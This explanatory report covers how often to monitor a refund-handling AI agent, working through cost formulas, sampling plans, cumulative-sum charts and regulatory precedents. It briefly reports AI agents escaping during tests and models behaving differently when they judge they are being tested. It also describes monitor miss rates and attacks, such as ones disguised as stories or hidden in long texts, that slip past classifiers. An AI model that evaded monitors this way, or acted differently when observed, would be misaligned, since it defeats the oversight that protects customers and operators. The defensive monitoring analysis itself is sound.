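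An audit that misses some faults has to run more often. If each audit finds an existing fault with probability q, the fault goes undetected for T(1/q − 1/2) days on average. With q = 0.5 that is 1.5T, and the best interval falls from 6.3 days to 3.7. The time needed to repair a fault doesn't affect the best interval, because it adds the same cost however often the shop audits.

The formula assumes that harm grows steadily. If the harm becomes irreversible at some point, the shop also has to check before then, and it should use whichever interval is shorter.

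### Violations that are over in a moment

For a single action, a check is worth its cost if:

cost of the check < p × d × H

Here p is the chance that an action is a violation, d is the share of violations the check stops, and H is the harm from one violation. Suppose a check for personal data costs $0.002 per tool call and stops 90% of leaks. Suppose also that one call in 100,000 leaks data, close to the earlier rate of one session in 10,000, and that each leak does $5,000 of harm. The check is then worth $0.045 per call, more than 20 times its cost. Checking all 400,000 daily calls costs the shop $800 and prevents $18,000 of harm.

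By contrast, judging the writing quality of every reply can cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose it costs $0.05 to have a language model read a reply and get it rewritten if it is confusing or rude. If about 2% of replies are confusing or rude, the model catches 90% of them, and each one would otherwise do $1 of harm, then judging a reply prevents an average of $0.018 of harm, about a third of what it costs. For an agent that sends one reply in each of its 50,000 daily sessions, judging every reply would cost $2,500 a day and prevent $900 of harm.

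Judging a random 500 replies costs $25 and prevents only $9 of harm, so the sample doesn't pay for itself by correcting individual replies either. It is useful as an audit, to detect a rise in the overall share of poor replies. If an update doubles that share to 4%, the shop loses an extra $1,000 a day until someone notices. The first formula applies to this kind of fault. With c = $25 and one such fault per 100 days, the shop should take a sample about every two days.

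The judge would be worth using on every reply in any group where more than 5.6% are poor. Replies to customers who write in for the third time about the same order might be one such group.

The value of d depends on timing as well as on the monitor's accuracy. An hourly check that can reverse only a quarter of bad refunds in time has a d of at most 0.25, even if it detects every one. For a leaked e-mail, an after-the-fact check has a d of zero, though it can still reveal a fault that would cause more leaks.

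### Computing, delay and privacy

The price of a check depends mainly on how much computing it uses. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper from Google's AI laboratory, that having a language model monitor every interaction could double the cost of a service if the monitor is as capable as the model it watches. Companies have found cheaper arrangements, such as the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which screened the questions to and answers from Anthropic's Claude models and added 23.7% to the computing the models needed.

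OpenAI adopted a broader monitoring system after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to produce their output, though this varies a great deal between tasks. The company didn't say how much of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the system's total computing use is unknown. If the refund agent cost $0.10 a session to run, a 20% overhead would add $1,000 a day, similar to the $800 in the privacy example.

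Developers of agent monitors often don't report how much overhead their monitors add. Dantas and colleagues list six systems and report that the developers of five didn't quantify it, but one of those five is ProbGuard, whose developers do give a time per decision. None of the studies they reviewed measured how much longer a whole task took with monitoring.

That time matters for blocking checks. If the shop can add three seconds to its reply time and all eight tool calls come before the reply, each check can take at most 0.375 seconds. The shop could then use a slower, more thorough check on only one or two of the calls, whatever its price.

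Full coverage also reduces privacy, because the monitor reads every customer's messages and the stored traces are another copy of personal data that could leak. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to decide from the start what to log, who may see it and how long to keep it. Companies can limit the intrusion by having software read everything and people read very little. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reads whole conversations, including the agents' reasoning, but shows people only the ones that look problematic.

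### False alarms and tired reviewers

Suppose the privacy check wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable calls. On 400,000 calls a day, that produces 400 false alarms, while the agent leaks data only four or five times. About one alarm in 100 is real. If an employee takes five minutes over each alarm and costs $36 an hour, the false alarms cost $1,200 a day, more than the computing. They also take 33 hours, a full day's work for four people.

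Even with this expense, the check prevents far more harm than it costs, provided the employees recognise the real leaks. Computer security teams have long had trouble with this. Srikumar and Nguyen write that analysts who face thousands of alerts a day routinely miss critical ones, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

The most direct evidence about agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an agent that writes software, and it used to ask its user for permission before most actions. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic changed one permission request partway through each session to show a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands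 shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

The classifier had allowed only six of the commands that testers refused. Using both checks would therefore have stopped 943 commands, instead of 937 with the classifier alone, a very small gain for all the interruptions.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it was about to replace most permission requests with the classifier. The testers had none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Real users approve 97% of requests, but most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove they are inattentive. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is better evidence of how much attention they pay. People seem to think about a decision when it comes up rarely and concerns something substantial.

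For the shop, inattention lowers d. If an employee has to confirm each privacy alarm before the message is stopped, the check costs $0.005 per call, including the employees' time. The check is worth $0.045 per call if employees recognise every real leak. If they recognise only 5%, like the testers late in a session, it is worth about $0.002, which is less than it costs. Reviewing an alarm isn't the same task as approving a routine request, so the employees might do much better. The shop should still reduce the number of alarms before it hires more people to read them.

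When a check blocks actions by itself, false alarms interrupt the agent's work instead. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call and eight calls per session, a check would interrupt about 3% of sessions, or nearly 1,600 a day. How much this disrupts the work depends on what happens next. Claude Code receives the reason for a block, and it usually finds a safer route or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to manual approvals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for customers who connect their own software to its Astra model, where a task stops if the monitor pauses it. In ChatGPT, the system may ask the user to review the action, and the user can then continue.

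### Layered checking

The shop can avoid much of this expense by running a cheap check on everything and a costlier one only on what the cheap check flags. The average cost per item is then:

k₁ + e × k₂

where k₁ is the cost of the cheap check, k₂ the cost of the costlier one and e the share of items that the cheap check passes on, or escalates.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed Anthropic's screening system in this direction. They started with a language model that read every exchange between a user and Claude to detect help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In their first layered version, a model about a third as expensive read everything and escalated about 10% to the larger model. This cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger model on all traffic, and the first check accounted for 77% of that cost. Escalating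 fewer cases would have saved little, so they looked for a cheaper first check.

They found one in a linear probe, a small program that calculates a weighted sum of numbers the monitored model has already produced while writing its answer. In one example, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computing than a small separate model. The production version runs a probe on all traffic and escalates 5.5% of it. It uses 3.5% as much computing as the system they compare it with, which is built like the one from 2025. A month of tests on real traffic showed that it would refuse 0.05% of queries, so its false-alarm rate is at most 0.05%.

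A shop that rents its model usually can't read those internal numbers, so its first check would be a pattern search or a small language model. It could also skip checking actions that can do little harm. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier doesn't examine file searches or edits inside the user's project, because searches change nothing and users can review and undo the edits. If five of the refund agent's eight calls only look something up, the shop could skip them and check 150,000 calls a day instead of 400,000. It would still have to record the lookups, because rules about the order of events may depend on them.

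Layers save money and reduce false alarms, but they can let more violations through. Claude Code's classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and then reasons at length about any action it has flagged. Anthropic measured both stages:

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
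| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The longer reasoning cleared most false alarms, but it also released about 11% of the dangerous actions that the quick decision had flagged. In a design like this, the second stage can only release actions, so the two stages together never catch more than the first does alone. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A refund monitor could make a similar mistake by accepting a manager's approval of a different refund.

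Kramár and colleagues divide the work differently. Their probe looks for requests to help with cyberattacks. It decides by itself when its score is very low or very high, and leaves the cases in between to a language model. The two make different mistakes, as results for the probe they selected and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, show:

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
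| False alarms on harmless security questions | 7% | 14% |
| Misses among short attack requests | 9% | 9% |
| Misses among attacks hidden in very long texts | 3% | 6% |
| Misses among attacks built up over several messages | 26% | 14% |
| Misses among attacks disguised as stories | 42% | 21% |

When the probe passed 8% of requests to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone. One combination improved on Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy. The comparison also depends on how errors are weighted. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and they wanted to stop almost no innocent users. The shop would need its own weights, since a leaked customer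 file does far more harm than a delayed e-mail.

A first check that takes little compute can miss far more attacks in long texts than in short ones. In their tests, the simplest probe, which was trained on short texts, missed 14% of short attack requests but 99% of those hidden in very long texts. If the shop tests its pattern search only on brief messages, it may not notice that the search fails on long ones, and the attacks it misses will never reach the language model that runs after it.

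For this reason, the shop needs a third layer, in which people read a random sample of the sessions that passed. Suppose the cheap check flags 500 sessions a day and passes 49,500, and employees read 250 of the passed sessions and find no breach. By the rule of three, up to 1.2% of the passed sessions, or about 590 a day, could still contain one. To lower that limit to five, they would need to read nearly 30,000 sessions a day. The sample can reveal a failure that has become common or a type of leak nobody had thought of, but it can't show that the miss rate is low.

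### Planted test cases

The shop can measure the miss rate much more cheaply by creating violations itself and counting how many the monitor catches. It might copy 300 real traces, insert a leak into each copy and run the monitor on them. If the monitor misses 30, its miss rate is 10%, with a margin of about 3.4 percentage points. The shop can then estimate how many real breaches the monitor missed from the number it found:

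breaches missed = breaches found × miss rate / (1 − miss rate)

If the monitor found 32 real breaches last week, it probably missed three or four. The shop got this estimate from 300 test cases, and it is far more useful than "up to 590 a day".

Altered copies don't test whether the monitor receives every message from the live system. To test that, the shop can create fictitious customers and have a test version of the agent send their data to an outside address that the shop controls, so a missed message harms nobody. The shop has to keep these planted cases out of its statistics on real breaches.

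Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and kept another set secret. Anthropic then improved the classifier. The improved version caught about half of the secret attacks that the classifier had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The secret set matters because a developer can adjust a monitor until it catches the examples the developer has seen.

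Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Real cases may be harder to catch. In earlier measurements of the same product, the classifier missed 17% of real dangerous actions and 5.7% of artificial attempts to send data out, though the comparison isn't exact because these were different kinds of action. A real mistake by a helpful agent can look reasonable in a way that an invented attack doesn't. The shop's planted cases should therefore include quiet leaks, such as the message about a customer's surgery, and copies of any real leaks the shop has found.

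Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers was a planted test of human monitors. The shop can test its employees the same way by adding a few known leaks to the alarms and the random sample they read. Otherwise it can't tell whether "no breach found" means that there was no breach or that a tired reader missed one.

### Budgets and the price of severe harm

A company with a fixed budget should first buy the checks that prevent the most harm per dollar. In the examples above, the privacy check prevents $22.50 of harm for each dollar of computing, while judging every reply prevents 36 cents. Srikumar and Nguyen argue, though without data, that companies instead monitor what their engineering budgets allow, because logging every step, running a second AI system and paying people to review alarms are all expensive. They compare this to a hospital that decides which patients to monitor by the price of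 the sensors.

OpenAI's experience fits their argument only in part. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concludes that safeguards it already used in its public products would have detected the incident. It hadn't applied them to the tests in which the agents escaped. But OpenAI says that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. If so, it chose according to risk but estimated the risk wrongly. The amount of computing the new system needs may also have influenced what it chose to monitor, but OpenAI's account doesn't make this clear. The company has since extended monitoring to every outside customer's use of Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

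A budget based on risk can therefore fail when someone underestimates p. It can also fail when H leaves out some of the harm, because the formula gives a defensible answer only if H includes the harm to everyone affected. Suppose a leak costs the customer $5,000 but costs the shop only $50, because few customers learn where the leak came from. If the shop counts only its own loss, the privacy check is worth $0.00045 per call, less than a quarter of its price, and the shop will not buy it.

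Nobody can estimate the chance or size of the most severe harm precisely enough. Suppose the agent could send out the entire customer database. The chance per call could be one in 10 million or one in a billion, and the harm could be $10 million or $1 billion. With d = 0.9, a check is worth somewhere between $0.009 and $90 per call. That range justifies the $0.002 check but doesn't settle whether a $0.05 check is worth buying. An average is also a poor guide to a loss that would close the business, because the shop couldn't make up for it with savings in later years. Some people would also object to the calculation itself, because it treats exposing someone's medical history as acceptable whenever preventing it costs too much.

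One way around this is to set limits on some quantities and optimise only the rest. Dantas and colleagues propose such a rule for choosing between monitoring systems. They would first exclude any system that adds too much delay or can't express enough of the safety requirements, then choose from the rest the one with which the agent completes the most tasks both safely and correctly. They haven't been able to apply the rule, because no study in their review reports all three measurements consistently on the same tasks.

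The shop can adapt this by setting its minimum conditions for preventing severe harm before it looks at prices. For instance, it could require that every outgoing message be checked, that the check miss fewer than 5% of planted leaks, and that any leak it detects be blocked before the message is sent. The shop would then buy the cheapest arrangement that meets those conditions. It would use the two cost formulas for requirements such as reply quality, where a wrong estimate costs only money. If it can't afford any arrangement that meets the conditions, the agent shouldn't send free text to outside firms.

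## When should the frequency change?

The sampling rates and intervals worked out so far are based on the agent failing at about the same rate over time. If it starts to fail more often, the shop needs to check it more often, and if it works well for a year, the shop may be paying for more reading than it needs. Factories have the same problem with their products, and some use inspection plans in which the sampling rate depends on what the inspector finds.

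### Plans that adjust themselves

In 1943 the American statistician Harold Dodge published a plan for goods that come off a production line one at a time. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes how it works:

1. The inspector examines every item until i items in a row have no defect.
2. From then on, the inspector examines only a fraction f of the items.
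3. As soon as one of these has a defect, the inspector returns to step 1.

If each item has the same chance p of a defect, full inspection lasts for u items on average, and v items go past during sampling before the inspector finds a defect:

u = (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ) / (p(1 − p)ⁱ)
v = 1 / (fp)
share inspected = (u + fv) / (u + v)

With i = 100, f = 10% and a defect rate of 1%, u is about 173 and v is 1,000. The inspector examines all 173 items and 100 of the 1,000, which is 23% of the total. If the factory corrects every defect the inspector finds, about 0.77% of items are still defective.

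| Defect rate before inspection | Share inspected | Defect rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 3% | 70% | 0.90% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

The last column never rises above about 1.1%, because worse production leads to more inspection. Other pairs of i and f give almost the same ceiling. With i = 140 and f = 5%, the inspector examines 18% of items instead of 23% when the defect rate is 1%, but 79% instead of 70% when it is 3%. A factory that knows its usual defect rate can use the tables in *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan* (Shankar and Mohapatra, 1994) to find the pair that meets a required ceiling with the least inspection.

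The ceiling of 1.1% depends on statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as a constant probability of a defect, with each item independent of the others. Lieberman (1953) had already proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan guarantees a ceiling without this assumption, but that ceiling can be much higher. Suppose every item is good during full inspection and defective during sampling. The inspector finds a defect after 10 items on average, so nine defects get through, and then 100 good items follow. That leaves 9 defects in 110 items, or 8.2%.

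For the refund agent, Dodge's plan reacts too strongly to a single failure. The shop allows 5% of sessions to go wrong, so one wrong resolution is no reason for alarm, and with i = 100 employees would end up reading 95% of all sessions. A plan that judges a whole batch at a time fits better. The best-known set of such plans is an international standard, ISO 2859-1, which Vandenbemden, in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, traces back to a US military standard. The inspector takes a random sample from each batch, or lot, and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. How strict the next inspection is depends on the results of the previous ones. FAO's *Information Document on Practical Examples of Sampling Plans*, which the UN's food agency wrote for the food trade, quotes the rules for tightened inspection from the standard's 1999 edition, and SQC Online's *Switching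 Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the full set:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Tightened to no more sampling | Five lots fail during tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced | The switching score reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | One lot fails |

Tightened inspection allows fewer defects, and reduced inspection uses a smaller sample. The switching score rises by two or three points for each good lot and returns to zero after a poor one. A producer therefore needs at least ten good lots in a row to earn the smaller sample, and loses it after one failure. Under the third edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), an inspector may also skip some lots if both the producer and the product qualify.

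The standard also covers records and administrative procedures, so the shop could treat each day's sessions as a lot. Suppose it reads 500 sessions a day and accepts the day if at most 33 went wrong. If the agent's failure rate is exactly at its 5% limit, about one day in 20 fails by chance, but the chance of two failures in a given five days is only about 2%. If the failure rate doubles to 10%, almost every day fails and the shop tightens its inspection after two days, perhaps by reading 2,000 sessions a day, which halves the margin of error. If five days fail under the tighter inspection, reading more sessions won't help, and the shop should restore an earlier version of the agent.

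A factory can hold back a batch that fails inspection, but the shop's customers already have their answers by the time an employee reads the sample. The shop can only look for the wrong answers and reopen those cases. This is usually good enough when the behaviour being checked is correct resolution.

### Why the privacy requirement needs a fixed rate

These plans depend on failures that turn up in every sample, but privacy breaches occur in only about one session in 10,000. Under Dodge's plan with i = 100 and f = 10%, employees would find a breach once every 100,000 sessions, or every two days. They would then read every session until 100 in a row were clean, about three minutes of traffic, and go back to reading one in ten. Over a month they would read 10.1% of sessions, compared with 10% if they had never changed the rate.

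A longer clean run would make the plan more cautious, but with i = 30,000 the employees would have to read 69% of all sessions and would still miss 31% of the breaches. Dodge's calculation also assumes that the factory corrects every defect the inspector finds, but the shop can't recall a sent e-mail.

The military standard made an exception for such cases. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) defines a critical defect as one likely to make a product dangerous to people who use or depend on it, or to stop a major item such as a ship or aircraft from doing its job. The buyer may require the supplier to inspect every unit for these defects. The 2026 edition of the ISO standard still has a clause on critical defects.

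The automatic privacy check should therefore keep examining every outgoing message, however long the shop goes without finding a leak. The shop can vary how much its employees also read. After a leak, for example, they might spend a week reading every message to the firm that received it, and search older traces for similar messages.

High traffic is a poor reason to check for leaks less often. The system that Mertz and Nunes developed for tracing software lowers its sampling rate when the monitored application slows down, and it switches monitoring off for short periods to measure how fast the application runs without it. Both have little effect on an estimate of an average, but a leak that occurred while monitoring was off would not be recorded.

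### Detecting a slow decline

The rule of two failed days in five quickly detects a doubling of the failure rate, but it can miss a smaller change. If the rate rises from 5% to 6%, only about one day in four has more than 33 failures in the sample, so the shop has a 37% chance of tightening its inspection within the first five days.

A cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses from day to day. If xₜ is the number of wrong resolutions in the sample on day t, the shop calculates:

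Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. The number k lies halfway between the acceptable result and the one the shop wants to detect. A sample of 500 contains 25 failures on average at 5% and 30 at 6%, so k is 27.5. Suppose the threshold is 20 and the samples on eight successive days look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
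| Failures in the sample | 24 | 29 | 31 | 27 | 33 | 30 | 33 | 32 |
| Sum | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 18 | **22.5** |

No day has more than 33 failures, so the rule for lots would have accepted all eight days, but the sum passes 20 on the last day. The sum was last at zero on day 1, which suggests that the problem began on day 2, so the shop can look for a cause there. Because the sum can't fall below zero, months of good results don't hide a recent decline, whereas they can in a confidence sequence that averages all sessions since the start.

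The choice of threshold is a trade between quick detection and false alarms. These are approximate averages for the shop's sample:

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms at 5% | Time to detect a rise to 6% | Time to detect a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 to 6 weeks | 4 days | 1 day |
| 20 | About a year | 8 days | 1 to 2 days |
| 30 | 6 to 7 years | 12 days | 2 days |

If the failure rate rises to 6%, the shop has 10 days to deal with it before its staff can no longer correct the extra failures, so a threshold of 30 is too slow. A threshold of 20 is fast enough on average, but the alarm could come after the tenth day if the samples happen to contain few failures. The better choice depends on what the shop does when the alarm goes off. If employees only read more sessions for a few days, a false alarm every five or six weeks does little harm, and the shop can set the threshold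 at 10. If an alarm takes the agent out of service, the shop will want fewer false alarms. It could also use two thresholds, reading more sessions at 10 and restoring the old version at 30.

### Changes that call for an immediate check

A chart can only detect a change after it has affected customers. The shop makes many of the changes itself and knows about them in advance, so it has no reason to wait for the next scheduled check. The guidance that Dempsey and colleagues wrote for US agencies also provides for assessments that follow an event rather than a calendar. At least five kinds of change should lead to a check at once:

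- A new model version can alter any of the agent's behaviour, so the shop should check all four requirements again. If it rents the model, the provider may replace it without much notice, and each trace should record which version the agent used.
- A new prompt, meaning the standing instructions the agent receives, can have effects its author didn't intend. "Be generous to loyal customers" might lead to larger refunds.
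- A new tool, such as one for issuing gift vouchers, may give the agent a way around the monitor, so the shop has to extend its rules to the tool first.
- A new permission can make the same mistake more harmful. An agent that could read one order and can now read a customer's whole history has more to leak.
- A new group of users may write in ways that nobody tested. If the shop opens in Poland, a search for British telephone numbers will miss Polish ones.

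Changes outside the agent can also be a reason to change how often it is checked. When the returns policy changes, an agent that behaves as before starts to make mistakes. A change to the monitor can also make failures appear or disappear even though the agent hasn't changed.

Before releasing a new model version, the shop could run its planted leaks and fake refunds through a test copy. It could then give the new version 1% of the traffic, or 500 sessions a day, and have employees read all of them. This resembles the start of Dodge's plan, when the inspector examines everything because nobody yet knows how good the product is. Starting small also limits the damage from a bad version. If the new version resolves only 80% of sessions correctly, the trial produces 75 more wrong resolutions a day than the old version would, compared with 7,500 more if the shop switched all its traffic at once.

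ISO intends its standard for lots from one producer and one production process, and a new model is in effect a new process. When the model changes, the cumulative sum and the switching score should therefore restart from zero, and an agent that had qualified for a smaller sample should no longer get it.

### Checks that nobody can predict

Some violations are deliberate. Suppose employees can ask the refund agent to return money for goods that a colleague has received at the counter, and one of them thinks about inventing a return. Game theorists call this an inspection game, because the best choice for each side depends on what the other side does. The employee gains g if nobody notices and loses L if someone does. With a sampling rate of s and a reader who recognises every false return, cheating doesn't pay on average if:

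(1 − s)g − sL < 0, which means s > g / (g + L)

If a false return gains the employee $40 and being caught would lose them $360 in pay, L is nine times g and the sampling rate has to exceed 10%. If readers miss one false return in five, the rate has to exceed 12.5%. For a $900 false return with the same penalty, it has to exceed 71% even if readers miss none, so the shop should check large refunds much more often than small ones. If an employee who is caught loses only the money from the false return, L is zero and no sample deters anyone.

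This works only if the selection is random. An employee who knows that the readers take their sessions from the morning can invent returns in the afternoon at no risk, even if the readers examine 10% of the day's sessions. An employee who can work out the count can also avoid a check of every tenth session. The shop can tell its staff that it reads 10% of sessions, which may help deter fraud, but it should pick the sessions only after they have ended, using a method that nobody can predict. The 2026 edition of the ISO standard includes procedures for randomly choosing which lots to inspect when an inspector skips some.

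A changing sampling rate can become predictable. Dodge's plan reaches its worst case, with 8.2% of items defective, only if the producer behaves well during full inspection and badly during sampling. A dishonest employee who learned that the shop had returned to its normal rate could do this on purpose. The shop should therefore not reveal which stage the plan is in, and even the plan's lowest rate should be high enough to deter cheating.

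Deterrence probably applies better to the people who use the agent than to the agent itself. An employee can weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the risk of losing their job. A faulty agent that refunds the wrong amount isn't weighing a gain against a penalty, so a higher risk of discovery won't change what it does. The shop can retrain or replace an agent after a violation, but it has little reason to assume that this prospect influences the agent as the threat of dismissal influences a person. Checks on the agent are useful mainly because they find faults the shop can repair.

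Random selection still matters for the agent, because models can behave differently when they judge that they are being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The shop should therefore sample real sessions, keep out of them any sign that someone will read them later, and make its planted cases look as much like ordinary requests as it can.

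## What do standards, laws and monitoring tools prescribe?

The shop based the intervals and sampling rates in its plan on its own estimates of harm, cost and failure rates. A standard or law might prescribe different ones. Nuclear inspectors and car makers have had rules that set such figures, but there are no comparable figures for agents yet. The shop can still learn from a US computer security guide that lists criteria for choosing a frequency, and from a US rule for stockbrokers that prescribes a check on every order. If it operates in the European Union, it also needs to know what the AI Act requires.

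### Ten criteria from computer security

The NIST guide by Dempsey and colleagues is for US federal agencies. A 2002 law requires these agencies to assess their security controls, such as firewalls and procedures for closing old accounts, as often as the risk warrants and at least once a year. The guide doesn't prescribe intervals within that limit, but it lists ten criteria for choosing them. The last column of this table applies those criteria to the refund agent.

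| Criterion | Use in computer security | Possible use for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the control changes | Check system settings more often than personnel screening | Check the agent's prompt and tool list more often than the refund limit itself |
| Impact level of the system | Check high-impact systems most often | Check an agent that moves money more often than one that summarises meetings |
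| Critical function | Check firewalls and log servers more often | Test the payment monitor and the trace recorder more often |
| Known weaknesses | Check more often until someone repairs them | Read more messages about health while the pattern search misses them |
| Risk tolerance | Check more often in organisations that hold much personal data | Check more often than a shop that stores no addresses |
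| Current threats | Check more often, for a while or permanently, after a new kind of attack | Read more sessions after customers share a trick for getting refunds |
| Known vulnerabilities | Scan at least monthly if the maker releases repairs monthly | Test at least as often as the provider updates the model |
| Results of risk assessments | Watch the records of any activity that an assessment found risky | Read more messages to a firm that receives much free text |
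| Reviews of the monitoring plan | Adjust the frequencies after each review | Test a monitor more often after it misses planted leaks |
| Reporting duties | Collect data at least quarterly for a quarterly report | Measure resolution at least monthly for a monthly report |

All ten criteria make sense for an agent, but they have no weights and can conflict. For example, the program that enforces the refund limit performs a critical function, which is a reason to test it often, but it hardly ever changes, which is a reason to test it seldom. One shop could use the list to justify daily tests and another could use it to justify yearly ones. The criteria also leave out whether anyone can undo the harm.

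This omission matters more for agents than for firewalls, because an agent can do irreversible harm in a single action. The criteria are therefore most useful for deciding how often to test the monitors themselves. Dempsey and colleagues give a good reason for such tests when they compare collecting measurements from unassessed controls to using a broken scale.

The most useful example is a single control for managing user accounts, which has ten requirements and four enhancements. One requirement is to identify the types of account a system has. Those types seldom change, so an agency can check them infrequently. Another is to deactivate the accounts of people who have left, which needs more frequent checks because staff come and go. One enhancement makes the system disable inactive accounts automatically. This suits frequent monitoring because it is automated and likely to change.

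The shop can split the checks on its refund limit in the same way. It might review the $500 figure once a year and compare the list of managers who can approve refunds with the staff list every week, while the monitor compares every payment with the limit. A single frequency for all three checks would be wrong for at least two of them.

Under the guide, senior officials in a large organisation set a minimum frequency for checking each control, and the owner of each system decides whether that system needs more frequent checks. Controls that many systems share may also need checking more often. If the shop ran five agents behind one payment monitor, a fault in the monitor would expose all five.

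Dempsey and colleagues warn that a sample may fail to capture the variation in the whole population and so give a false picture of security. They ask assessors to sample enough types of object, enough objects of each type, and enough to account for the differences they expect within a type. For the shop, a sample of 500 sessions with only three in Polish would contain too few of that type. Dempsey and colleagues don't define "enough", but they suggest statistical tools for working it out. They allow assessors to add hand-picked cases to a random sample, but warn that other ways of sampling can introduce bias. They also note that automation can reduce the need to sample, as it does for the shop's reply times.

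The guide's event-driven assessments apply to agents almost unchanged. Agencies define in advance which events require an immediate check, and the suggested events include incidents, new information about threats, significant changes to a system and new responsibilities. The shop's plan already covers changes to its own agent, but it should also cover incidents elsewhere, for instance when another shop reports that a customer tricked a similar agent into issuing vouchers.

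NIST has not replaced the guide by Dempsey and colleagues since publishing it in September 2011. The guide's publication page lists no other version, and NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* page, updated in February 2026, still directs readers to the guide. Newer work concerns how to carry out the checks. *Testable Controls and Security Capabilities for Continuous Monitoring*, a draft by Takamura and Licata that NIST opened for comment until April 2025, provides a method for finding controls that software can test and for writing those tests. In its 2026 report on deployed AI systems, NIST treats the right frequency as an open question.

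### A limit on every order

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) went much further for brokers with direct access to a stock exchange. Its 2010 market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires checks at very different frequencies. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. JD Supra's legal summary, *SEC Adopts New Rule*, explains that these controls must be automated and act before the trade.

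| Duty | Coverage | Timing | Equivalent at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject orders above the limits | Every order | Before it reaches the market | Blocking check on refunds |
| Send trade reports to surveillance staff | Trades that result from market access | Immediately after the trade | Live list of refunds paid |
| Review whether the controls are effective | The broker's market-access business | At least once a year | Review of the monitors and their rules |

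The rule lets each broker choose appropriate limits, but the broker must check the total across all orders as well as each order. The shop's monitor also checks a total, which is how it catches two $450 refunds on the same order. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that the yearly review must follow written procedures, and that the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply and that the review took place.

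Knight Capital's software failure in 2012 shows why a review cannot replace the check on each order. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed new software in late July on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program was supposed to stop buying or selling once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares, which left the program unable to detect when an order was filled, and had not retested it.

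On August 1, 212 customer orders activated it, leading to more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight eventually lost over $460 million. That is about 1,500 trades a second and an average loss of roughly $10 million a minute, though the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares. A check at the end of the day would have come hours after the damage, and the next yearly review could have been months away.

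Knight's unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, which should have caught the fault, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. By the end, the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. If these positions had grown at an even pace, their total would have passed $2 million in about one second.

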